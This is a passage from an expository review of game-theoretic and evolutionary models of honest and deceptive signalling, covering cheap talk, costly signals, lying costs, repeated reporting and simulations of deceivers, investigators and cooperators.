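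The equilibria can be derived in a few steps. The sender prefers whichever available action is closest to t + b. If a sender in one state prefers the higher of two actions, so does a sender in any higher state, so the states that lead to each action form an interval. A receiver who learns only that t lies between two cuts does best to choose the midpoint. At a cut $t_i$ between two intervals, the sender must be indifferent between the two midpoints, which means that its ideal action lies halfway between them:

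$$t_i + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_{i-1}+t_i}{2} + \frac{t_i+t_{i+1}}{2}\right)$$

This rearranges to

$$t_{i+1} - t_i = (t_i - t_{i-1}) + 4b$$

So each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If there are N intervals and the first has length ℓ, the lengths add up to 1 when

$$N\ell + 2bN(N-1) = 1$$

Since ℓ must be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1.

Take a bias of 0.05. The condition becomes N(N − 1) < 10, which three intervals satisfy and four do not. With three, the first interval has length (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.133, and the next two have lengths of about 0.333 and 0.533. The cuts are therefore near 0.133 and 0.467. Equilibria with fewer intervals exist as well:

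| Intervals | Cuts | Receiver's actions | Receiver's expected loss | Sender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.0858 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.0233 | 0.0258 |
| 3 | 0.133, 0.467 | 0.067, 0.3, 0.733 | 0.0159 | 0.0184 |

Suppose t is 0.1 and there are three messages. The sender would like an action of 0.15. The honest message, "below 0.133", leads to an action of 0.067, which is 0.083 too low. The next message up leads to 0.3, which is 0.15 too high. So the sender tells the truth, although it would exaggerate slightly if it could.

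A modest conflict of interest therefore makes the report vaguer but leaves most of its value. The three messages remove about 81% of the loss the receiver would have with no information. Both sides would still do better with complete honesty, which would reduce the receiver's loss to zero and the sender's to b², or 0.0025.

As the bias grows, the number of possible messages falls. A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven intervals, and a bias of 0.1 allows at most two. At 0.25 or above, the only equilibrium is babbling. Sobel and Crawford proved that equilibria have this interval form under much more general assumptions. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found incorrect statements in the proof, but confirmed the theorem with a corrected proof.

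The limit at 0.25 applies to a single message that always arrives as sent. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, show that a little noise can help both sides. With a bias of 0.1, the receiver's expected loss is 0.0308 in the best equilibrium without noise. If a random message replaces one message in every 126, there is a three-interval equilibrium with a loss of 0.0300. In that equilibrium, garbled messages look like the message for the lowest states, so a receiver who hears that message allows for an error and chooses a higher action. Senders want a higher action, so those in low states are more willing to identify themselves. Noise can also make some communication possible at biases between 0.25 and 0.5. Long conversations can also achieve more than a single message, even when only one side has private information, as Aumann and Hart (2003) show in *Long Cheap Talk*.

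### Signals that cost something

If every sender wants the same response, cheap talk fails, but a costly signal may still be honest. In the 1970s, the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that large antlers and bright plumage are signals of this kind. As Sobel describes the argument, healthier males can produce them more easily than weaker ones, so females can use them to judge health. Alan Grafen turned the idea into a mathematical model in 1990. According to *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, the idea was contested until then, and Grafen concluded that any trait that signals quality must be a handicap.

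The Sir Philip Sidney game, which John Maynard Smith devised, is a small model of the same problem. A chick is either hungry or well fed, and its parent has some food but does not know which. Let n be the survival that a hungry chick loses if it gets no food, h the smaller loss for a well-fed chick, and d the parent's loss if it gives the food away. Begging costs the chick c. Because the two are related, each counts the other's survival at a fraction r of its own. If the parent feeds only chicks that beg, food is worth n − rd to a hungry chick and h − rd to a well-fed one. Only hungry chicks beg if

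$$h - rd \;\le\; c \;\le\; n - rd$$

If n = 0.8, h = 0.3, d = 0.2 and r = 1/2, food is worth 0.7 to a hungry chick and 0.2 to a well-fed one, so begging is honest if it costs between 0.2 and 0.7. The parent's rule is also sound, because feeding a hungry chick is worth 0.4 to the parent, more than the 0.2 it gives up, while feeding a well-fed chick is worth only 0.15. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* notes that full honesty in Maynard Smith's model requires a relatively high cost.

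That cost can outweigh the benefit of honesty. Suppose half of all chicks are hungry and begging costs 0.2. Counting relatives at half weight, the chick's average payoff is 1.2 and the parent's is 1.275. If nobody begged, the parent would do best to feed every chick, and the averages would rise to 1.4 and 1.3. Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann pointed out that honest signalling can leave both parties worse off than no signalling. An honest equilibrium is therefore not necessarily the cooperative outcome. Bergstrom and Lachmann also studied a version with free signals, which can be honest if the relatives' interests are close enough. In the example, free signals can be honest if a well-fed chick loses 0.1 or less by going without food, because the chick then does at least as well by leaving the food with the parent.

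Later work distinguishes the cost of cheating from the cost of honest signalling. In the calculation above, the well-fed chick's cost of begging prevents lies. If begging had a cost of 0.2 for a well-fed chick and none for a hungry chick, only hungry chicks would beg, and no chick would bear a cost in equilibrium. *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* makes the similar point that, when signals vary in strength, weaker signals can have little or no cost if the cost rises sharply where a signal would become dishonest. Researchers may then find the cost only by making chicks beg dishonestly, which is difficult because full chicks do not beg voluntarily.

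This fits the evidence better than the older view. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* cites findings that begging calls are much less of a burden than biologists often assumed, and that peacocks with longer trains take off faster than those with shorter ones. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, reject Zahavi's principle as erroneous. Their criticism does not refute the narrower claim that lying stops being worthwhile when it harms the liar enough. This suggests that, for artificial agents, a penalty on false reports could replace a fee on all reports, so that honest agents would not be charged.

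### When lying has a cost

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a penalty for lying to the Crawford-Sobel game. The sender claims a particular state, and the penalty grows with the size of the lie. It may come from audits, the work of falsifying records, or an aversion to lying. Credulous receivers can create a similar penalty, because a receiver who takes an exaggeration literally may do more than the sender wanted.

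Suppose the cost of claiming m when the state is t is k(m − t)². For the receiver to learn each state exactly, claims must rise fast enough that no sender gains by imitating a slightly higher state. With the quadratic losses used earlier, Kartik's equation becomes

$$m'(t) = \frac{b}{k\,(m(t)-t)}$$

If the sender in state 0 tells the truth, the exaggeration m − t grows from zero as the state rises and levels off at b/k. With a bias of 0.05 and k = 1, the sender soon claims about 0.05 more than the truth, and the receiver subtracts it to recover the state. But claims cannot exceed 1, so every sender in a state above about 0.93 claims 1, and the receiver learns only that the state is in that range.

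Both sides do better in this example when lying carries a penalty. The receiver's expected loss falls from 0.0159 in the best cheap-talk equilibrium to less than 0.0001, and the sender's falls from 0.0184 to about 0.005, even with the penalty included. Yet almost every report is now false, whereas a sender in the cheap-talk equilibrium could name the right interval and never lie. Ranking the two equilibria by their number of false statements would therefore favor the cheap-talk one, which conveys much less information. A sender who decided to be literally truthful would do badly, since the receiver would still subtract 0.05 from the report.

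Kartik finds that when the state has an upper limit and the truth is the least costly claim, some senders who observe states near that limit make the same claim, however large the cost of lying is. Reports approach the exact truth as the cost grows, and most senders make the highest claims as it shrinks towards zero. A designer therefore needs to know that the cost is large relative to what a sender gains by exaggerating, not just that lying has some cost.

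### Repeated reports

Two agents that meet again can punish lies themselves. Suppose they play the report game repeatedly and agree to report truthfully until someone detects a lie, after which both misreport forever. The punishment is credible because mutual misreporting is an equilibrium of the single-round game. Farrell and Rabin describe a similar arrangement between two firms that restrict output to keep prices high.

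Let δ be the discount factor, the weight that an agent gives to a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. It can also stand for the probability that there will be a next round. Let q be the probability that a lie is detected. Two agents that stay honest earn R in every round, worth V = R/(1 − δ) in total. An agent that lies once earns T now. With probability q it then gets P in every later round, and otherwise honesty continues. The lie does not pay if

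$$V \ge T + \delta\left[(1-q)V + q\,\frac{P}{1-\delta}\right]$$

Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{(T-R)+q\,(R-P)}$$

If an agent can't gain from one lie, it can't gain from a series of lies either, because an undetected liar faces the same choice again in the next round. With the report game's payoffs (T = 3, R = 2, P = 0), the threshold for δ is 1/(1 + 2q). The last column of this table treats δ as the probability of another round.

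| Probability of detecting a lie | Lowest discount factor | Expected number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 51 |

So honesty can survive quite poor detection if the agents expect to deal with each other for long enough. But the formula makes two assumptions that may fail in practice. One is that detection is public, so both agents know when to start punishing. If only the victim knows, its partner may mistake the punishment for a new betrayal.

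The other assumption is that there are no false alarms. Suppose an honest round also triggers the punishment, with probability f. The threshold for the report game then becomes 1/(1 + 2q − 3f). If agents detect a quarter of lies and f is 0.05, the lowest discount factor that sustains honesty rises from 0.67 to 0.74, and the agents can expect a false alarm to end their cooperation after about 20 rounds if nothing else ends it first. At the same detection rate, if f reaches 1/6, no amount of patience makes honesty an equilibrium. With a milder punishment, agents would lose less cooperation after a false alarm, but the punishment would also deter fewer lies.

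Agreeing to such an arrangement raises Aumann's objection again. An agent that plans to lie in the first round would also propose the agreement, because it gets 3 in that round instead of 0 if its partner accepts. Farrell and Rabin note that the proposal becomes credible if the punishment is sufficiently worse for the cheat than never having cooperated. Permanent misreporting does not meet that condition, because it only returns the agents to where they started.

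### Other equilibria and unseen lies

Finding one honest equilibrium is not enough. Babbling is also an equilibrium in every cheap-talk game above, and misreporting in every round is an equilibrium of the repeated report game at any discount factor. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) explain in their survey *Strategic Information Transmission* why the usual methods for discarding implausible equilibria do not help. Those methods restrict what a receiver may believe after an unexpected message, but a babbling sender can choose at random among all the messages, so none is unexpected.

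Another way to choose between equilibria, described by Sobel, is to check whether the sender in the lowest state does at least as well as it would if the receiver knew the truth. With a bias of 0.05, that sender wants an action of 0.05 but would get 0 if the receiver knew the state, a loss of 0.0025. The equilibrium with three intervals passes because it gives the sender an action of 0.067, which is a smaller loss. The equilibria with two intervals and one interval give it 0.2 and 0.5, so both fail.

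Farrell and Rabin argue instead from shared language. They consider babbling absurd when a worker and an employer both want the worker in the job that suits her, because the employer would have to treat a plain and credible statement as noise. But the same reasoning can count against an honest equilibrium. In another example, a worker named Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If she reveals it, the employer hires her for that task and she gets 2. If she reveals nothing, the employer does best to hire her as a manager and she gets 3. She reveals the task in one equilibrium, but this requires the employer to interpret every possible remark, even "I won't tell you", as naming one of the tasks. Farrell and Rabin find this implausible and expect her to keep quiet.

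None of these arguments shows how agents would arrive at an equilibrium. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* makes this criticism of equilibrium models in biology, including Grafen's. Even when an honest equilibrium exists, a population may settle at a partly or wholly dishonest one. Working out which equilibrium it will reach requires a model of how behaviour changes over time.

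Another common error is to assume that agents detect every lie. Take two agents in the repeated report game with a discount factor of 0.5 and no false alarms. If both are honest, each earns a discounted total of 4. If every lie is detected, a liar earns 3 once and nothing afterwards, so honesty is an equilibrium. If only a quarter of lies are detected, an agent that lies in every round until it is caught can expect 3/(1 − 0.5 × 0.75), or 4.8, so honesty is no longer an equilibrium.

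## Letting honest and deceptive strategies compete in a population

Evolutionary game theory provides such a model. It starts with a population whose members use different strategies and works out which ones spread. This can show which of several equilibria a population reaches, and whether it settles at all. The theory began in biology, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* points out, the evolution can also be cultural. Among software agents, for example, owners might copy the settings of whichever agents earn the most.

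### How strategies spread

Let $x_i$ be the share of the population that uses strategy $i$, $f_i$ the average payoff of that strategy against the current population, and $\bar f$ the average payoff of everyone. The replicator equation is

$$\dot x_i = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

where $\dot x_i$ is the rate at which the share changes. A strategy spreads if it earns more than the average and shrinks if it earns less. A strategy that nobody uses stays at zero, however well it would do.

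In the report game (T = 3, R = 2, P = 0, S = −1), let h be the share of honest agents. An honest agent earns 3h − 1 on average, a misreporter earns 3h, and the population average is 2h. The replicator equation becomes $\dot h = -h(1-h)$, so the honest share declines whenever both strategies are present. If 99% of agents are honest at the start, half are honest after about 4.6 units of time and 1% after about 9.2. Over that time, the average payoff falls from 1.98 to 0.02, even though the strategy that spreads always earns more than the other.

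In the stag hunt with Farrell and Rabin's payoffs, stag hunters earn more than rabbit hunters if they make up over 7/8 of the population. This is the same threshold as for one hunter's confidence that the other will hunt stag. A population that starts above it ends up all hunting stag, and one that starts below it ends up all hunting rabbits.

A related idea is the evolutionarily stable strategy, which a few users of another strategy cannot invade once it is common. Write u(s, t) for the payoff of strategy s against strategy t. Then s is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy t, one of these holds:

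- u(s, s) > u(t, s), so the newcomers do worse against the residents than the residents do against each other.
- u(s, s) = u(t, s) and u(s, t) > u(t, t), so the newcomers do equally well against residents but worse than residents when they meet newcomers.

Misreporting is evolutionarily stable in the report game because, against a misreporter, another misreporter earns 0 and an honest agent earns −1. Honesty is not stable because, against an honest agent, a misreporter earns 3 and another honest agent earns only 2. Every evolutionarily stable strategy is a Nash equilibrium when everyone uses it, but the reverse is not true. Babbling, for instance, is an equilibrium but is not evolutionarily stable. If nobody listens, an agent that changes its messages earns the same as before, so nothing stops the messages from drifting.

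Simulations of finite populations usually replace the equation with a rule for imitation. Under the Fermi rule, agent i compares its payoff $P_i$ with the payoff $P_j$ of another agent and copies that agent's strategy with probability

$$W = \frac{1}{1+\exp[(P_i-P_j)/K]}$$

K measures how noisy the choice is. With K = 0.1, an agent has a 50% chance of copying another that earns the same, a 73% chance if the other earns 0.1 more, and a 27% chance if it earns 0.1 less. Vieira and Fontanari (2024), in *A Soluble Model for the Conflict between Lying and Truth-Telling*, use a rule under which agents copy only better earners, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. In an infinite, well-mixed population, where anyone can meet anyone, that rule gives the replicator equation.

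### The Deceiver's Game

Sarkadi and Lewis (2024), in *The Triangles of Dishonesty*, introduced a three-strategy game, which Song and colleagues later placed on networks. Deceivers send whatever information will give others false beliefs. Truth-tellers are honest and don't check the information they receive, while investigators are honest and do check it. Let β be the benefit of deceiving a truth-teller, θ the cost of deceiving, γ the cost of checking, and ε an "exposure penalty". The table shows the row agent's payoff, and the column agent's payoff is the negative of that.

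| | Deceiver | Truth-teller | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver | 0 | β − θ | (1 − ε)(γ − θ) |
| Truth-teller | θ − β | 0 | γ |
| Investigator | (1 − ε)(θ − γ) | −γ | 0 |

Payoffs here are relative, so a truth-teller who meets an investigator gets γ, the amount the investigator spent on checking it. When a deceiver meets an investigator and ε is 0, the one with the lower cost gets the higher payoff.

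With the standard values β = 0.5 and γ = 0.25, and with θ = 0.4 and ε = 0, deceivers beat truth-tellers by 0.1, truth-tellers beat investigators by 0.25, and investigators beat deceivers by 0.15. So each strategy beats one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors.

The three strategies are in balance when they all earn the same. The average payoff is always 0 because every gain is someone else's loss, so each strategy must earn 0. For deceivers and truth-tellers this means

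$$0.1\,x_T - 0.15\,x_I = 0, \qquad -0.1\,x_D + 0.25\,x_I = 0$$

There are therefore 1.5 truth-tellers and 2.5 deceivers for every investigator. The balance point is 50% deceivers, 30% truth-tellers and 20% investigators.

Changing the cost of deception gives three different outcomes. If θ is below 0.25, deceivers beat both other strategies and take over. If it is above 0.5, deceiving a truth-teller costs more than it brings in, so truth-tellers beat both others and take over. Between these values the strategies form a cycle, and the balance point is

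$$x_D = \frac{\gamma}{\beta}, \qquad x_T = \frac{\theta-\gamma}{\beta}, \qquad x_I = \frac{\beta-\theta}{\beta}$$

| Cost of deception (θ) | Outcome | Deceivers | Truth-tellers | Investigators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Deceivers take over | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | Cycle | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| 0.4 | Cycle | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.45 | Cycle | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 0.6 | Truth-tellers take over | 0% | 100% | 0% |

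Within the cyclic range, raising the cost of deception does not reduce the share of deceivers at the balance point. Fewer investigators are needed to keep deceivers from spreading, so the share of investigators falls and the share of truth-tellers rises. Lowering the cost of checking does reduce deception. If γ falls to 0.1 while θ stays at 0.4, deceivers make up only 20% of the population at the balance point. *Costly hide and seek pays* (2014) reports similarly surprising results in a prisoner's dilemma with conditional cooperators and defectors who pose as cooperators. In that model, deceit can do better when it is costly, and catching defectors at a higher rate need not help cooperation. The paper attributes both results to cycles of this kind.

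Under the replicator equation, a population that starts away from the balance point never reaches it. With θ = 0.4, the quantity $x_D^{0.5}x_T^{0.3}x_I^{0.2}$ stays constant over time and is largest at the balance point, so the population circles that point in a closed loop. When truth-tellers are common, deceivers spread by exploiting them. Investigators then spread by catching deceivers. Once deceivers are rare, truth-tellers replace the investigators, because checking lowers the investigators' payoff. Over a full loop, the average composition equals the balance point, so deceivers average half the population, but their share at any moment may be far above or below that.

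Song and colleagues found these cycles in simulations of 900 agents using the Fermi rule. At θ = 0.4, the cycles appeared in a well-mixed population, on a square grid, and on a scale-free network, in which a few agents have many connections and most have few. A mutation rate of one in 100,000 kept them going. Without mutation, two of the three strategies typically died out by chance, leaving the whole population using the third.

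Comparing results between these networks is complicated because agents add up their payoffs over all their partners. An agent has four partners on the grid and 899 in the well-mixed population, so an average advantage of 0.01 per encounter adds up to 0.04 and about 9, respectively. With K = 0.1, an agent would copy the better earner with a probability of 60% on the grid and almost certainly in the well-mixed population. Differences between the networks therefore partly reflect how reliably agents copy better earners.

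The game is also zero-sum, so it is not a social dilemma. It describes rivals who care about relative standing, and that assumption matters. Song and colleagues report that in Sarkadi and Lewis's work, deception became evolutionarily stable only when agents cared about doing better than others, not when they cared solely about their own payoffs.

The exposure penalty has a different problem. As the formula is written, it helps deceivers throughout the cyclic range. There θ is greater than γ, so γ − θ is a loss for the deceiver, and multiplying it by 1 − ε makes it smaller:

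| Exposure penalty (ε) | Deceiver's loss to an investigator | Deceivers at balance | Truth-tellers at balance | Investigators at balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0.09 | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| 0.8 | 0.03 | 66% | 8% | 26% |

Song and colleagues found that raising ε moved the cycles towards deceivers and investigators, and concluded that exposure penalties alone do not stabilise truth-telling. But the shift occurs because raising ε in their formula reduces the deceiver's loss from exposure. If exposure instead added 0.1 to the loss (and to the investigator's gain), deceivers and truth-tellers would each make up about 42% at the balance point. These simulations are therefore not evidence that penalties fail. The experiments that add agents committed to honesty or investigation avoid this problem because they set ε to 0.

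### Liars and believers

Unlike the Deceiver's Game, which builds the response to a lie into each strategy, sender-receiver models let lying and believing evolve separately. Capraro and colleagues simulated their dice game with 500 to 1,000 players, each starting with a random rule for sending messages and another for receiving them. Players earned payoffs against four random partners and imitated one another by the Fermi rule with K = 0.1. The results depended on who gained from a lie that the receiver believed.

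| Type of lie | Who gains | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Spiteful | Neither | Everyone tells the truth and believes |
| Black | Sender | Most lie and most disbelieve |
| Altruistic white | Receiver | Most lie and most disbelieve |
| Pareto white | Both | Any share of liars or believers, depending on the payoffs |

For spiteful lies, the evolutionary analysis adds evidence about which equilibrium a population will reach. The game has one equilibrium in which senders are honest and receivers trust them, one in which everyone lies and nobody believes, and one in which players randomise. The simulated populations all reached the honest one, which Capraro and colleagues attribute to its higher payoffs. The starting mix probably helped too. Telling the truth earns more than lying if more than one receiver in six believes, and believing earns more than disbelieving if more than one sender in six is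 truthful. The simulations started with about half the senders truthful and about half the receivers believing. Universal lying and disbelief is also evolutionarily stable, so a population that started close enough to it would stay there, although everyone would earn less.

In simulations with black lies, the shares of liars and disbelievers varied with the payoffs and differed from the equilibrium share of five-sixths for each. When the receiver lost 0.5, players who both lied and disbelieved made up about 90% of the population for most values of the sender's gain, and their share rose towards 100% as that gain increased. These figures are averages over up to 2,000 runs, so the mix in any single population may differ.

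Pareto white lies show why the rate of truth-telling can be a misleading measure of success. When the receiver gained 0.5 from an error and the sender gained very little, nearly everyone told the truth and nearly everyone disbelieved it. As the sender's gain grew, liars who believed others became more common. Each player gets the same payoff whether everyone tells the truth and disbelieves others or everyone lies and believes others. A researcher who recorded only the messages would judge the first population honest and miss that almost no one in it trusted what they were told.

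Vieira and Fontanari (2025), in *When Less is More*, simplify the game further by replacing the die with a coin, so that a receiver who disbelieves a lie always finds the truth. Senders win when receivers guess wrong, and receivers win when they guess right. Players keep their roles and imitate only others in the same role. Let x be the share of senders who lie and y the share of receivers who believe. Let $A_s$ and $A_r$ be the stakes, meaning the difference between winning and losing for a sender and for a receiver. Apart from a common scale for time, the replicator equations are

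$$\dot x = A_s\,x(1-x)(2y-1), \qquad \dot y = -A_r\,y(1-y)(2x-1)$$

Lying spreads while more than half of receivers believe the messages they get, and belief declines while more than half of senders lie. The shares of lying senders and believing receivers cycle around one half without converging to it.

Finite populations follow these loops only for a while. With 1,000 players in each role, the simulations matched the equations for about one loop. Eventually one strategy died out in each role, and without mutation the population stopped changing. The average time to reach that point grew in proportion to population size.

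The role with more at stake was more likely to lose. Suppose winning rather than losing is worth 4 to a receiver and 1 to a sender. Receivers then copy successful peers four times as readily as senders do, so they are likely to settle on one strategy first. If they all become believers, no disbeliever is left to copy, and the senders can learn to lie. If they all become disbelievers, the senders can learn to tell the truth, which also makes the receivers guess wrong. Vieira and Fontanari found that, from an even start, the advantage of the role with less at stake grew with population size, and that in the limit of very large populations this role always wins.

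From an even start, higher stakes for receivers do not make senders less honest, because liars take over in half the runs whichever role has more at stake. In that limit, when senders win, they lie to believers in half the runs and tell the truth to disbelievers in the other half. When receivers win, half the runs end with honest senders and half with liars.

The starting mix can change this in smaller populations. In one set of simulations, 90% of receivers began as disbelievers and senders had much more at stake. Truth-telling spread quickly among the senders because it misled receivers who disbelieved them, and the receivers then learned to believe. Nearly every run ended with honest senders and trusting receivers. This effect weakens slowly as the population grows, because a large population moves far enough around its loop for the starting mix to stop mattering.

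The same mechanism may explain an odd result in the dice game. Capraro and colleagues found that when black lies gained the sender only about 0.01, nearly everyone lied and nearly everyone believed. In one such case the receiver lost 1, a hundred times the sender's gain. Belief could therefore have become almost universal before lying spread far, leaving too few disbelievers to copy once lying became common. If so, a small amount of mutation should remove the effect by letting disbelief reappear.

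Leaving a strategy out of a model can have an equally large effect. In the coin game of Vieira and Fontanari, players take either role at random, so there are four strategies. The population cycles if all four are present and the stakes are equal. If it starts with equal numbers of only three types, without liars who believe others, it settles at about 87% honest believers and 13% lying disbelievers. If honest disbelievers are left out instead, with the same payoffs, the percentages are reversed.

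### Lying about the past

When agents meet repeatedly, they can also lie about what they did before. Gregg Hartvigsen's *The Evolution of Lying in a Spatially-Explicit Prisoner's Dilemma Model* places 1,600 agents on a 40 by 40 grid whose opposite edges join. Each agent is a cooperator or a defector by default, and the payoffs are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Agents play tit-for-tat, copying a partner's last move, but they have to ask the partner what that move was. The partner tells the truth with some probability.

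Each agent plays each of its four neighbours twice per round, once asking and once answering. After each round, a neighbour's offspring replaces each agent, with higher-scoring neighbours more likely to reproduce. In a tenth of cases, the offspring's probability of telling the truth then moves up or down by 0.05.

Populations that began as an even mix of cooperators and defectors ended up all one type. Honest cooperators took over when everyone initially told the truth with probability 0.75, but lying defectors took over when that probability was 0.65. The threshold between these outcomes is roughly 0.7 to 0.75. Mixed populations that began with random levels of truthfulness, averaging 0.5, also ended up as lying defectors.

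Honest cooperators score 24 per round, or 3 in each of eight games. Lying defectors score 20. They get 5 in each of the four games where a neighbour believes their claim to have cooperated, and 0 in each of the four where they believe a neighbour's claim. If they told the truth, they would all defect and score only 8. Lying makes a population of defectors better off because it tricks them into cooperating half the time. In this model, honesty is the cooperative choice only when the agents also cooperate.

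The paper's invasion analysis finds that a lone lying defector can invade any other kind of population, although the paper describes both final populations as stable. Among honest cooperators, the defector scores 32 in its first round (5 in each of four games and 3 in each of the other four), while each neighbour scores 21. Honest cooperation is therefore not evolutionarily stable here. It lasts in the simulations because only truthfulness mutates, so a cooperator's descendants can become liars but never defectors.

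In the mixed populations that start at 0.75, most defectors give themselves away, and they presumably die out before their descendants have time to become good liars. Faster mutation might let some of them survive, which would raise the threshold. There is therefore little reason to expect the same threshold outside this simulation.

### Signals that evolve before play

Agents may also signal before they act. If nobody in a population uses a particular signal, a few newcomers can use it to recognise each other. Robson (1990) called this a secret handshake in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*. Suppose everyone hunts rabbits and earns 7. The newcomers send a free signal, hunt stag with anyone who also sends it, and hunt rabbits with everyone else. They get 7 from the residents and 9 from each other, so they do better than the residents however few they are. The population can now reach the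 better equilibrium without 7/8 of its members having to hunt stag first.

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the same trick works only for a time. Newcomers to the report game can be honest with those who give the signal and misreport to everyone else. They earn 2 from each other while the residents earn 0, so they spread. But an agent that gives the signal and then misreports gets 3 from them, so false signallers spread next. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) describes the final step for a signal that slightly lowers the sender's payoff. Once everyone defects, agents that skip the signal do better, and the population returns to where it began. The signal is therefore a reliable sign of honesty for only part of the cycle, and agents that still trust it later are exploited.

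A larger set of signals may make it harder for defectors to pass as cooperators, because cooperators can switch to a signal that defectors have not yet copied. Santos, Pacheco and Skyrms (2011) found in *Co-evolution of pre-play signaling and cooperation* that increasing the number of signals helped cooperation in finite populations, even though the signals initially had no meaning.

When signals have a cost, the level of cooperation still depends on the game. In well-mixed populations, *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026) finds that cooperation survives in the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game (another name for chicken), but defection remains more common. In the stag hunt, cooperation becomes nearly universal. This fits the difference between the two handshake cases, since a false signaller gains by exploiting cooperators in a prisoner's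 dilemma but not in a stag hunt.

Networks can help free signals work in the prisoner's dilemma as well. Song, Shen and Han (2025), in *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation*, let agents announce an intention to cooperate or stay silent before they play. Mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection 0, exploiting a cooperator 1 + r, and being exploited −r. There are four strategies:

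- Unconditional cooperators signal and cooperate.
- Conditional cooperators signal, and cooperate only with others who signal.
- Open defectors stay silent and defect.
- False signallers signal and defect.

Conditional cooperators and false signallers pay a "reasoning cost", and the other two pay nothing. In a well-mixed population, defection took over unless agents paid little attention to payoffs when imitating. On a grid of 40,000 agents, cooperation could survive because cooperators formed clusters and mostly met each other. Conditional cooperators displaced open defectors, unconditional cooperators displaced conditional ones by avoiding the reasoning cost, and open defectors displaced unconditional cooperators. With r = 0.2, the survivors depended on the reasoning cost:

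| Reasoning cost | Strategies that survive |
|---|---|
| 0 | Mostly false signallers |
| Small, up to about 0.14 | Conditional cooperators, open defectors, false signallers |
| About 0.14 to 0.16 | All four |
| About 0.16 to 0.26 | Both kinds of cooperator, open defectors |
| Above about 0.27 | Open defectors |

A moderate reasoning cost helps honesty because it also applies to false signallers, which makes it partly a cost of lying. The result depends on this modelling choice. A false signaller always signals and defects, whatever the other agent does, so it is not obvious that it needs to reason more than an open defector. Deceiving may well take more effort for people, but the extra cost could be close to zero for a program that sends a fixed message, and false signallers do best when it is.

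Limiting the model to four strategies also affected the results. An agent can signal or stay silent, and has two possible responses to a signal and two to silence, which makes eight strategies. In the four-strategy paper, the other four were expected to complicate the dynamics without changing the main result. Song, Ogbo and colleagues (2025), in *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation*, then tested all eight. Defection still won in well-mixed populations. But on the grid, a high level of cooperation persisted up to about r = 0.3, whereas with four strategies it declined rapidly above about 0.15.

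Much of the difference came from a strategy that Song, Ogbo and colleagues call suspicious cooperation, which the first model left out. Its users stay silent, cooperate with others who are silent, and defect against anyone who signals. Silence lets them coordinate with one another, and they exploit unconditional cooperators without making a false announcement. In a weak dilemma (r = 0.02) with a reasoning cost of 0.06, suspicious cooperators displaced unconditional cooperators, and open defectors then displaced the suspicious cooperators. Conditional cooperators displaced the open defectors, and unconditional cooperators displaced the conditional ones. The cycle kept cooperation going even though in one of its steps agents who had told no lies exploited cooperators.

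False signallers still reduced cooperation in stronger dilemmas. With r = 0.2 and a reasoning cost of 0.1, false signallers exploited conditional cooperators, open defectors displaced the false signallers because open defection costs nothing, and conditional cooperators displaced the open defectors. Cooperation fell to a low level that the paper calls a "valley of deception". Cooperation was higher at a cost of 0.02, where seven strategies coexisted, and at 0.18, where the cost was too high for false signallers to survive. It collapsed above about 0.25. An experiment that tested only one reasoning cost could therefore have found either that free signals support cooperation or that they undermine it.

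## Adding deceivers to a public goods game

Most evolutionary models of lying match agents in pairs, so a liar misleads one partner at a time. When a group pools its knowledge, a single deceiver can convince everyone that it contributes and still receive an equal share of what the others contribute. Sarkadi and colleagues simulated this case with their public goods game for groups of five. They asked whether deceivers would undo cooperation in a population that already punishes free-riders, and which kind of policing would restore it.

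### The strategies

Each simulated population has 100 agents, which use some of these strategies:

- Cooperators contribute, and pay a small tax to the agents that do the policing.
- Open defectors contribute nothing and risk fines from punishers.
- Loners stay out of the game and always get 0.3.
- Peer-punishers contribute, and pay 0.7 for each open defector they meet to fine it 0.7.
- Pool-punishers contribute, and pay 0.7 towards punishment before every game, whether or not anyone defects.
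- Deceivers contribute nothing but look like contributors, so punishers leave them alone.
- Investigators contribute, and pay to question other agents and fine the deceivers they find. They ignore open defectors.

Two hybrid strategies combine investigation with peer punishment or with pool punishment.

Each simulation began with 100 open defectors and ran for 100,000 games. Agents copied strategies that earned more, and occasionally switched strategies at random. Loners allow cooperation to start. Open defectors earn nothing from each other, so loners displace them, and once most agents stay out of the game, a few contributors can earn more than the loners by playing among themselves.

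### What it costs to look honest

A deceiver's cost has two parts. The first is cognitive load, the effort of keeping up a false story. Let $n_A$ be the number of agents that the deceiver must convince, which is everyone who appears to contribute, including other deceivers. Let k be the deceiver's communicative skill, from 0 to 1, and let trust t be the share of the population that does not openly defect. The second part is leakage, the evidence that investigators can pick up. It depends on the number of investigators $n_I$ and the penalty for deception Γ, which is normally 0.8. Sarkadi and colleagues define the two as

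$$\text{load} = n_A\,(1-t)(1-k), \qquad \text{leakage} = n_I\,(1-k)\,\Gamma$$

The deceiver loses 4/99 of the sum of the two, where 4/99 is the chance that a given agent is one of its four partners in a game.

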